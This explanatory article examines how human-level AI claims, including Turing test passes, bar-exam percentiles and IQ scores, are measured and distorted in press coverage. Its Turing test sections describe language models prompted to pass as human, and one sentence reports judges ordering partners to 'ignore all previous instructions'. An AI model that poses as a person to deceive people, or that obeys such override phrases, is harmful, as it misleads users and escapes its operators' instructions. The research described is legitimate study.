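# How headline claims of human-level AI performance were made and misreported

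## What does it mean to say that an AI performs at human level?

A human-level claim states that an AI system equals or beats people at a task, on a test, or in general. Researchers have compared machines with people since the early days of AI, and press offices and news outlets have turned many of these comparisons into headlines. Three university headlines show the range. The University of Illinois at Chicago published *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* in July 2013, after giving a program part of a children's IQ test. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) was about a chatbot that some judges took for a boy. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) was about a language model and the licensing exam for American lawyers.

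Turing tests, IQ tests and exams compare a machine with people in different ways. In a Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and decides which is the person, so people serve as both judges and competitors. An IQ test compares a score with those of people in one age group. An exam has a pass mark, which a candidate can reach regardless of how others score. "Human level" can refer to any of these comparisons, so a reader needs to know which one a claim makes before believing or rejecting it.

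### The six components of a claim

Every claim that an AI performs at human level has six parts: the system and its settings, the task, the scoring rule, the human baseline, the pass mark, and the inference from the test to an ability.

The system being tested is rarely a bare model. Testers usually put the model inside a *harness*, the software around it during a test, which sets its tools, its memory and how its context is handled. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. Researchers dispute how often the harness matters that much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and found that switching harnesses usually changed about as many results as rerunning the same one.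 *Elicitation* is a broader term for the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, reasoning time and the harness. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% when testers connected it to the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with a minimal adapter, and 73.4% with the full one. Hardware can also affect scores. Engineers at Anthropic held the model, the harness and the tasks constant, and success rates rose as they gave the test machines more computing resources.

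The task is what the system had to do, and it is usually much narrower than the ability in the headline. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence of arithmetic with large numbers. A test can also fail because of *contamination*, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI found that parts of a public benchmark called BIG-bench had slipped into GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

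A scoring rule turns answers into a number, which is sometimes coarse. American high-school students who take the Advanced Placement biology exam get a grade from 1 to 5, and about 15% of them get a 5. A *percentile* is the share of a named comparison group that scored below a given score. GPT-4 also got a 5, which put it somewhere between the 85th percentile and the 100th. Its percentiles across exams ranged from below the 5th, in competitive programming, to about the 99th, on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test. OpenAI described the model as human-level on the majority of the exams, which is compatible with very poor results on some of them.

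A *human baseline* is the measured performance of particular people on the test the AI took, which testers use as the point of comparison. The baseline for *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, comes from two people attempting each task under a loose four-hour limit, with an AI coding assistant allowed. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 32.4% included a comparison with people. *Norming* is an expensive way to get a baseline, in which a large sample of a defined population takes the test so that a score can be placed within that population. For example, the international school survey PISA tests more than 400,000 students, who represent some 20 million 15-year-olds.

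Somebody also has to choose the pass mark. A bar exam score of 270 passes in Illinois, where the pass mark is 266, but fails in Arizona, where it is 273. The organizers at Reading set theirs at fooling judges more than 30% of the time. When a benchmark has no pass mark, writers tend to use the human average as one, often without saying so.

The last step is to infer an ability from the score, and then to infer how a product will perform or whether it can do a job. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a typical chain of such inferences: a model scores well on a battery of tests, an evaluator reads the score as general reasoning, a firm expects a product built on the model to do professional work, and someone authorizes its use because a human will check the output. Even good evidence for each link may not support the whole chain. One study may cover a bare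 model answering questions about texts that the testers supplied, and another a search tool whose memos lawyers review. Both may be sound studies of "legal reasoning", but the first does not support the second because the system, the task and the people are different. In a real case that Reynolds cites, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) because of how the tools were built, but researchers who later tested such tools found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

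### A worked example

On a hypothetical test, a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, or 80%. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, average 75% on the same questions. Specialists average 90%, and the best specialist gets 96%.

| Baseline | Model's gap | A headline the numbers permit | A headline they do not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 75% | 5 points ahead | "AI scores above average crowd worker on 200-question test" | "AI beats most people" |
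| Specialists, 90% | 10 points behind | "AI trails specialists" | "AI matches the experts" |
| Best specialist, 96% | 16 points behind | "Top specialist well ahead of AI" | "No specialist is safe from AI" |

The same data could support both "AI outperforms humans" and "Humans outperform AI" as headlines, depending on which humans the AI is compared with, and both headlines leave out who those humans were.

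A model that scores above the human average hasn't necessarily beaten most people, so the average alone can't support the claim "AI beats most people". Suppose 60% of the crowd workers had scored 90% and the other 40% had scored 52.5%. Their average would still be 75%, but the model, at 80%, would have beaten only 40% of them. To place the model among the workers, a reader needs all the workers' scores. The best specialist's score is also an unreliable benchmark, because it can rise but never fall as more specialists are tested.

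Then there is sampling error. The 200 questions are a sample of all the questions that the test's makers might have asked, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 80% ± 5.5 points,

or 74.5% to 85.5%. That formula misbehaves on small tests and near 0 or 100%, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for anything under a few hundred questions. A common replacement, the Wilson interval, runs here from 73.9% to 85.0%. The two barely differ at this size, but they can come well apart on smaller samples: *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) works through a score of 88% on 30 cases, where the textbook interval reaches up to 99.6% and Wilson's stops at 95.5%.

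The crowd workers' 75% lies inside the interval, so although the model outscored the average crowd worker on these 200 questions, it might not do so on the next 200. Its deficit against the specialists is very unlikely to be luck, because their 90% lies outside the interval. If the model had scored 80% on 300 questions, the lower end of the interval would have been just above 75%. Even this treats the 75% as exact, when it is also an estimate from a sample of workers. Because the model and the people answered the same questions, it would be better to compare their results question by question.

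### Changing the people changes the level

If 15-year-olds or a cross-section of adults answered those 200 questions instead, the 75% would change even though the model had not. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. It cites GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts averaged about 70% and leading models 85 to 88%, and a test of web research on which the best systems reached 50 to 70% of human performance. Both results compare AI with "humans", but the tasks and the people differ, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

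The researchers propose a single scale for such results, with the whole world population as its reference. They begin with questions whose human success rates are public, from school surveys such as PISA and from adult reasoning tests. A language model rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, among them logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The researchers then give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and ask it to estimate what share of everyone alive would answer correctly. From that share, *p*, they compute a difficulty level:

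L = −log_B(*p*)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has level 2.

A question's level depends on which people are used as the reference. One PISA question gives a formula linking the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute, and asks how fast a man with a pace of 0.80 metres is walking. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds tested solved it, which puts it at level 0.72 with them as the reference. If, hypothetically, 8% of all living people could solve it, its level with everyone as the reference would be 1.10, and an AI that solved it would look more impressive for the same answer.

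Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers checked their method on a smaller extrapolation, from a subgroup of test takers to everyone who took that test. On ICAR, a public collection of reasoning puzzles, the language models' estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, a school survey of mathematics and science across dozens of countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, whereas the subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83. By that measure, the adjustment made the estimates worse on the more varied test, and extrapolating to all of humanity is a much larger step than the one they checked.

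The levels were not comparable across abilities either. The base that best fitted the data was about 32 for volume, meaning how long a task takes, and about 5 for knowledge. Level 2 would then stand for roughly one person in a thousand for volume and one in 26 for knowledge. For social cognition, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, probably because the researchers had too few hard social cognition questions.

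Better data could fix much of this, but it would not settle which people AI should be compared with. As Romero and colleagues acknowledge, the world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier to reach than it would be against healthy, educated adults. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would work with the same instructions and tools as the machine. The same answers could put a system above the median of one group and below the median of the other. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that human level is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

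### From the test to the headline

A result typically passes from the test to the paper, the press release, the headline and then later citations. Components can be lost at any step, but each is most likely to be lost at a particular one.

When researchers write up a test, the settings tend to be the first detail they leave out. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers publish the model's name with the score and rarely disclose the harness. Papers often omit estimates of sampling error too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found error bars noticeably absent from question-and-answer tests, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

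Press releases and news reports can describe the human baseline less precisely than the paper does and draw broader conclusions from the results. One sentence in OpenAI's abstract describes GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but credits it with "human-level performance" on benchmarks. LawNext (2023) quoted the part about human-level performance and left out the qualification before it. The Illinois Tech release put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile without identifying the group of test takers, and its opening sentence generalized from the exam to claim that a program can do complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

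Press releases usually include the scoring rule and the pass mark, but headlines usually leave them out. The University of Reading's release explained the 30% pass mark and the five-minute chats, while its headline left both out and used the word "success". Headlines can also change the system's name. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* presents the model GPT-4 as a version of the product ChatGPT. The University of Illinois Chicago showed how much freedom headline writers have when it published nearly the same text about the same IQ result a second time, under the headline *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*.

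Writers who cite a claim later often rely on one another. A Gizmodo reporter dismissed the four-year-old story as nonsense when the press release arrived, but wrote about it because so many outlets were running it. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* lists media outlets and legal scholars who repeated the 90th-percentile figure. Corrections spread less well. The University of Reading first called its chatbot a "supercomputer", then changed the word to "computer programme" and added a note about the change. The copy on the science news site Phys.org, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), still uses "supercomputer".

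## Has a machine passed the Turing test?

Several programs have passed tests called Turing tests, but the organizers used such different rules that the results are hard to compare. The British mathematician Alan Turing found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and wanted to replace it with one that an experiment could answer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed a game for this purpose and separately predicted how well computers would one day play it. The best-known claim of a pass, from 2014, depends on treating that prediction as a rule of the game.

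### The game and the prediction

In the original game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

This standard is a comparison and sets no fixed pass rate. To apply it literally, an experimenter would first have to run the game with men and women and count how often the judge mistook the man for the woman. If that happened in 40% of games, a machine would have to fool the judge in 40% too. The usual version today replaces the man and the woman with a machine and a person, and both try to convince the judge that they are human.

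The number comes from a forecast later in the paper. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Guessing at random would give a judge a 50% chance, so judges could still usually identify the machine Turing forecast.

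The 30% pass mark comes from Turing's sentence that judges would be right at most 70% of the time, and so wrong at least 30% of the time. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah of Coventry University, who organized the 2014 contest, have defended using the sentence to set a pass mark. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), they grant that it reads like a prediction, but point out that Turing gave figures for the game nowhere else. They also quote his remark that "a considerable portion of a jury" of non-experts must be taken in. This helps their case a little, because a considerable portion can be less than half, but it doesn't support 30% in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test, which Turing fixed only for his forecast.

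### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The contest took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, with 30 judges and five programs. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes the arrangements. Each judge held five tests, chatting in each with a program and a hidden person at the same time in side-by-side windows. That made 150 tests and 300 conversations, but each program took part in only 30 tests, one with each judge. Each test lasted five minutes, which left about two and a half minutes per partner. In one transcript, the judge had time to ask each partner six short questions.

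The winner, Eugene Goostman, was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said in the University of Reading's press release that a boy of that age can claim to know anything but has a good excuse for not knowing everything. The persona also suited the contest because the organizers had warned the judges that some of the hidden people might be children. Many of the chatbot's replies were evasive. When a judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, it called the question provocative and refused to answer. When another asked about its weight, it replied that its grandfather had taught it not to volunteer information, then asked where the judge was from.

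Ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, failed to identify Eugene as a machine. The pass mark was more than 30%, so Eugene would have failed with nine judges, which is exactly 30%. Nine would have been enough under Turing's own wording, which allows judges to be right 70% of the time. Warwick and Shah's paper "Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity" gives the mark once as more than 30% and once as 30% or more.

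Thirty tests are also too few to estimate precisely how often Eugene would fool judges in general. The 95% Wilson interval for ten out of 30 runs from about 19% to 51%, so the result is consistent with a program that fools one judge in five or with one that judges cannot tell from a person. A program that fooled a quarter of judges on average would fool ten or more out of 30 in about one contest in five, and this contest had five entrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the trial as too small to show how an average interrogator would do, which is what Turing's forecast was about.

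The 33% is not quite a *win rate* either, which is the share of conversations in which the judge picked the machine over a real person as the human. At the Royal Society, the judges marked each partner separately as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah counted "unsure" in the machine's favor, although the press release said that Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. A judge could also call both partners human. One of the ten, an expert on robotics, did so despite knowing that one partner was a machine. Under a forced choice, that judge might have picked the real person.

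### The announcement and the dispute

The University of Reading announced that Eugene had passed the test "for the very first time", and quoted Warwick's prediction that the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting". The copy of the release on Phys.org, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history*, describes all five entrants as supercomputers, a word the university later withdrew. It also omits the number of judges and the contest details given in the university's archived release, so its readers could not know that 33% meant ten people.

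Other computer scientists objected within days. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, pointed out in the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that the 30% was a forecast for the year 2000. He thought human-level AI would have to hold up in much longer conversations, and that the designers had bent the rules by choosing a persona with limited English. He added that Eugene was a chatbot that could scan for keywords and pull stock replies from a database.

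Shanahan also denied that the result was a first, even by the organizers' criteria. In 1972, a chatbot called PARRY convinced 48% of psychiatrists that it was a person with schizophrenia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds PC Therapist, which fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot, which did even better in 2011. Warwick anticipated this objection in the press release, arguing that earlier contests had used the term "Turing test" loosely, whereas his had unrestricted topics, independent verification and more simultaneous tests than any before. Those conditions improve a contest, but they have no bearing on whether 30% is the right pass mark.

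The organizers had a better answer to critics who chatted with Eugene online and found it absurd. They said these critics already knew they were talking to a program, while a judge has to find out. Warwick and Shah recall an Oxford philosophy professor who took part in nine tests with his students in 2008 and then wrote in a journal that the machines were easy to spot. According to the organizers' records, the group had misidentified their conversation partners in four of the nine tests.

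The criticism of the persona is harder to settle. Evasion was part of the game from the beginning. In Turing's example, a player asked for a sonnet replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." But the same player then adds two large numbers and solves a chess problem. A persona that excuses poor English and ignorance of almost any subject leaves a judge much less to test, especially in two and a half minutes.

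Warwick and Shah eventually defended a much smaller claim than the one in the press release. They said that passing the test has no relationship to human-like intelligence, beyond showing that a program can hold its own version of a conversation for a short time. They kept the conversations to five minutes partly because they thought the technology was not ready for more, and they believed it would be extremely difficult for a program of the time to fool anyone for twenty. On that reading, Shanahan and the organizers largely agreed about what Eugene could do but disagreed about whether to call it passing the Turing test.

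### A stricter test with language models

Jones and Bergen (2026) used a stricter test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The two cognitive scientists, then both at the University of California San Diego, released the study as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *PNAS* in May 2026. Their judges also chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, but at the end they had to choose which was human. A system passed if judges picked it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

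Under this criterion, careless judges would pass any machine. The researchers therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. The test would be worthless if judges could not beat chance even against ELIZA, but they correctly identified the human in 77% of those games.

The researchers ran the experiment on 126 psychology undergraduates and repeated it with 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The *persona prompt* also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and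 uses slang. The researchers had chosen this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the result shows what a well-prepared system can do.

| System | Persona prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online workers | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
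| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the human in 185 of 254 games. The Wilson interval for that rate is 67% to 78%, compared with 19% to 51% for Eugene, so luck cannot explain the judges' preference. LLaMa's result is weaker because, although judges could not reliably tell it from a person, only the online workers picked it significantly more often than the human.

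Without the persona, undergraduates identified both models significantly more often than chance, but online workers did not. By the study's own criterion, GPT-4.5 therefore passed with online workers, who judged it to be the human 42% of the time, and failed with undergraduates, who did so 28% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they could ask one another about campus life and current slang.

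The 42% also shows how a small sample can help a machine under this criterion, since with only 76 games a win rate that is truly below 50% may not differ significantly from chance. In Eugene's contest, an extreme case, one success would have changed the result. Even if all ten of its successes had been proper wins, Eugene would have failed, because ten out of 30 is just significantly below 50% on a one-sided test. With eleven, it would have passed. A pass means much more when the sample is large, or when the win rate is clearly above 50%, as GPT-4.5's was.

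Shanahan had complained in 2014 that five minutes was too short, and for the journal version Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with a fixed 15 minutes. Judges and partners exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation, compared with 8 before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, marginally above chance, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA dropped to 17%. GPT-5's win rate was 14 points below GPT-4.5's earlier one, but the difference can't be attributed to the longer conversations alone because the model changed too. LLaMa is a better comparison because it was tested at both lengths. Its win rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

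Doubling the time again, or giving judges more at stake, might still change the result. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or more, expert judges, payment for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback.

### Which systems had the persona?

The headline figure depends on the persona prompt, which only some systems received. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had it in the five-minute experiments, and GPT-5 and LLaMa had it in the 15-minute experiment. GPT-4o never had it, so comparing its 21% with GPT-4.5's 73% does not measure progress between models. The fair comparison is with the 36% that GPT-4.5 scored on the basic prompt.

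UC San Diego's press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, misreported the study. It says the researchers gave each language model a persona, so a reader would conclude that GPT-4o had the same help as GPT-4.5 and did far worse. It also counts four language models, a total that must include ELIZA. It attributes the 36% to models "without explicit instructions", although the basic prompt explicitly told them to pass as human. It mentions the 15-minute replication but leaves out GPT-5 and its 59%, the least dramatic result for an OpenAI model with a persona.

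The release also describes the study as the first to test language models rigorously by Turing's method, but Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests of older models, in which judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. They do claim to be the first to report a pass.

A news story carried by Newswav repeated at least one of these errors, the claim that each of the systems had a persona. But the release was accurate on the most important point. Its summary made clear that the models passed only with the right prompt, and it gave the lower figures. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, got the rest right too, describing both prompts, giving the GPT-5 result, and listing the dependence on the persona among the study's limitations.

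### A test in Finnish

Jones and Bergen ran all their experiments in English and wrote the persona themselves. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) changed both in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They chose Finnish because language models are trained on much less of it, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen predicted in their preregistration that judges would identify the model, ChatGPT 5.2, as a machine.

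The researchers also had the model write its own persona. They described the experiment and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids sounding like an assistant. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

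Games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

With 36 judges, this study is weaker evidence than the American one. The interval around the 44% who were wrong runs from about 30% to 60%, so judges in general might do noticeably better than chance. The study also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to show that these judges could catch a machine at all. The length instruction may also have helped the machine by removing a clue. Jones and Bergen had concluded from the basic prompt that even strong models cannot easily work out for themselves what will seem human. This study still bears on that conclusion, because a newer model, when asked directly, wrote a persona that worked.

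The judges' reliance on colloquial Finnish helps to explain the result. They cited it as a sign of a human writer in 23 of the question-and-answer rounds, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The casual replies mostly came from the model. Judges did better when they relied on the model's known technical limits or on signs of a personal history. A model can also do well in one setting and badly in another. In a 2025 test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

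### Can an imitator be too good?

If a machine imitated a person perfectly, judges would pick it as the human half the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never exceed 50%, and that a higher score shows a flaw in the experiment. They made the point about an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, in which judges chatted with one partner at a time and took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of cases, but it applies even more strongly to the 73% result.

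They also list possible faults in the three-party test. The same people served as judges and as human partners, which may have confused them. The experimenters did not check that participants had understood the instructions, and did not pay them extra for a correct verdict. Almost a quarter of the judges who met ELIZA picked it as the human. Judges seemed to get worse with practice, although Jones and Bergen found a significant effect of practice only among the online workers.

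These faults could explain a win rate near 50%, but they explain 73% poorly. Confused or bored judges guess, and guessing pulls any win rate toward 50%. For the model to reach 73%, a large majority of judges must have had reasons for choosing it, and those reasons must have been wrong in a consistent way.

Rahimov and colleagues ran their own stricter test, with a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for the judge and the human partner if the judge chose correctly. Judges caught the machine in 22 of 31 games when it had a humanlike prompt, and in 27 of 29 when it did not. But the machine was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model by current standards, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the LLaMa in the San Diego study. Even this model fooled 29% of its judges when it had the humanlike prompt, and fooling one more would have put it over the 2014 pass mark. The experiment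 shows that stricter conditions help against a weak imitator, but not whether they would help against GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

Rahimov and colleagues have a point about the logic. Someone who knew about the 73% in advance could have reversed every verdict and been right 73% of the time, so the model was not indistinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen concede that one could call this a failure, but reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, a judge might well prefer the one with the livelier manner, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine. They also wonder whether the human partners would have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

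Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, specifically how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a human and departs from the judge's idea of an AI. Their data support this. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Not knowing something that any AI would know was one of the most reliable signs of a human. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge under both prompts but won twice as often when it played a character. The Finnish judges who trusted slang made the same kind of mistake, relying on an outdated idea of AI.

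If this view is right, a pass is good evidence that a model can pose as a stranger in a short chat, which matters for fraud and manipulation, but poor evidence of general intelligence. The result also may not last, because judges who learn that models can write slang will stop treating it as a sign of a human. In the San Diego study, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried known tricks, such as ordering their partner to ignore all previous instructions, though they may have been more skillful to begin with.

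### The same headline twice

In May 2026, the science site Neuroscience News ran the headline *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. An announcement in June 2014 had made much the same claim. The evidence behind these two announcements, and behind the Finnish result, was very different.

| Test | Best-known system | Its games | Time for both conversations | What counted as a pass | Judges who did not pick out the machine | 95% interval |
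|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society, 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 30 | 5 minutes | More than 30% | 33%, including any who were unsure | 19–51% |
| Jones and Bergen, first two experiments | GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | Up to 5 minutes | Not significantly below 50% | 73% | 67–78% |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | GPT-5 with persona | 150 | 15 minutes | Not significantly below 50% | 59% | 51–67% |
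| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own persona | 36 | No limit | Not significantly different from chance | 44%, and a further 8% undecided | 30–60% |

The headlines could be so similar because "passed the Turing test" sounds like a fact about a single, fixed test. Turing never fixed the pass mark, the length of the conversation or the choice of judges, so each organizer had to, and readers can't tell from the phrase what the organizer chose. Different people can also each claim the first pass. Warwick discounted the chatbots of earlier decades because their contests had been less strict. Jones and Bergen, who used a pass mark of 50%, wrote that no attempt in the past 75 years had succeeded, and those attempts included Eugene Goostman.

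## What does an IQ score say about a machine?

An IQ score compares a person with others in the same age group, so a machine's IQ score shows where a person in that group would rank with the same answers. Researchers disagree about whether it shows anything more. Unlike the Turing test, a professional IQ test has fixed questions, a scoring guide and a measured comparison group, so claims based on IQ tests should be easier to check.

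### How an IQ is computed

Publishers norm an IQ test before they sell it. A test taker's raw score is the number of points earned. In simplified form, it becomes an IQ like this:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around it, come from the test taker's age group, so the average IQ is 100 at every age by definition.

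Suppose a test taker earns 40 points on a hypothetical children's test. The IQ depends on which children supply the norms:

| Norms | Mean | Standard deviation | Calculation | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 40 | 10 | 100 + 15 × (0 / 10) | 100 |
| Five-year-olds | 48 | 10 | 100 + 15 × (−8 / 10) | 88 |
| Seven-year-olds | 68 | 15 | 100 + 15 × (−28 / 15) | 72 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an IQ of 72 is at about the 3rd percentile, so the answers that were average for a four-year-old would put a seven-year-old near the bottom of the class. The examiner uses a child's age to find the right row, but a machine has no age, so the tester has to choose which row to use.

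The phrase "the IQ of a four-year-old" is also misleading, because the average four-year-old and the average seven-year-old both have an IQ of 100. Headline writers who use it mean that the machine's raw score is typical of four-year-olds.

### ConceptNet 4 takes a preschool test

The best-known example is a study from the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts that MIT researchers had collected from web users. Each entry links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". A companion program, AnalogySpace, condenses the database to about 22,000 well-supported concepts and uses the patterns among them to rank possible answers.

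The researchers used the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, a test for children aged four to seven. Its American version was normed on about 1,700 children. A psychologist normally asks the questions in person, and the children answer in their own words. The real questions are confidential, so the researchers made up all the examples in the paper.

ConceptNet could not process the questions in this form, so the researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to translate them. Given "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", their program removed "why" and reduced the rest to two concepts, "put sunscreen" and "summer". It then kept only answers that suit a why-question, such as causes and purposes. The top answer was that sunscreen is used for "box". Questions about color needed a special routine because the system at first answered "blue" to almost all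 of them. The researchers point out that the scores depend on these programs as well as on ConceptNet.

Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers twice. Strict scoring counted only the system's top answer, and relaxed scoring counted the best of its top five. The norms for each subtest put the average at 10 and the standard deviation at 3. These are the scores against children who have just turned four:

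| Subtest | Example of the type | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "What is a house?" | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | "Pen and pencil are both ___" | 13 | 19 |
| Information | "Where can you find a penguin?" | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | Guess the thing from up to three clues | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | "Why do people shake hands?" | 7 | 7 |

The verbal IQ combines three subtests, normally Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary. ConceptNet's strict scores on these add up to 30, which gives an exactly average IQ of 100. Its Information score was average, but its Vocabulary score was one standard deviation above the mean and its Word Reasoning score was one standard deviation below.

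The test's rules also let the examiner replace one of the three standard subtests with Similarities or Comprehension. Replacing Word Reasoning with Similarities would have raised ConceptNet from the 50th percentile of four-year-olds to the 79th, an IQ of about 112. Replacing Vocabulary with Comprehension would have lowered it to the 21st, an IQ of about 88. The choice of age mattered even more. On the standard subtests, ConceptNet had an IQ of 100 when scored as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

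A minor software update changed the results too. The older release, which the researchers used first, scored 19 on Similarities under strict scoring. The newer release had about 5% more concepts and scored 13, two standard deviations lower. Its score under relaxed scoring rose, so it still found good answers but ranked them first less often.

Many of the wrong answers were unlike a child's. One practice question asked for an animal that lives in Africa, has a mane if it is male, and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Asked where food goes when you swallow it, the system answered "refrigerator". It also got some answers right, such as that people shower to become clean. An average score doesn't guarantee that a machine knows what a child with the same score knows, such as that a farm is not an animal.

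### The same study makes the news twice

The researchers first presented the work in 2013, on a poster titled *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. The title describes a test score, but UIC dropped the word "verbal" in its press release and announced that the system was "about as smart as the average 4-year-old". The release did include a warning from Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, that such uneven scores in a child might mean something was wrong.

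By 2015 the researchers were more careful. They still reported that ConceptNet's verbal IQ was equivalent to an average four-year-old's, but in the abstract of their paper they denied that the results showed it had a four-year-old's verbal abilities, citing its uneven subtest results and "ordinary common sense". The two statements are compatible because the score usually indicates those abilities in children but may not in a machine.

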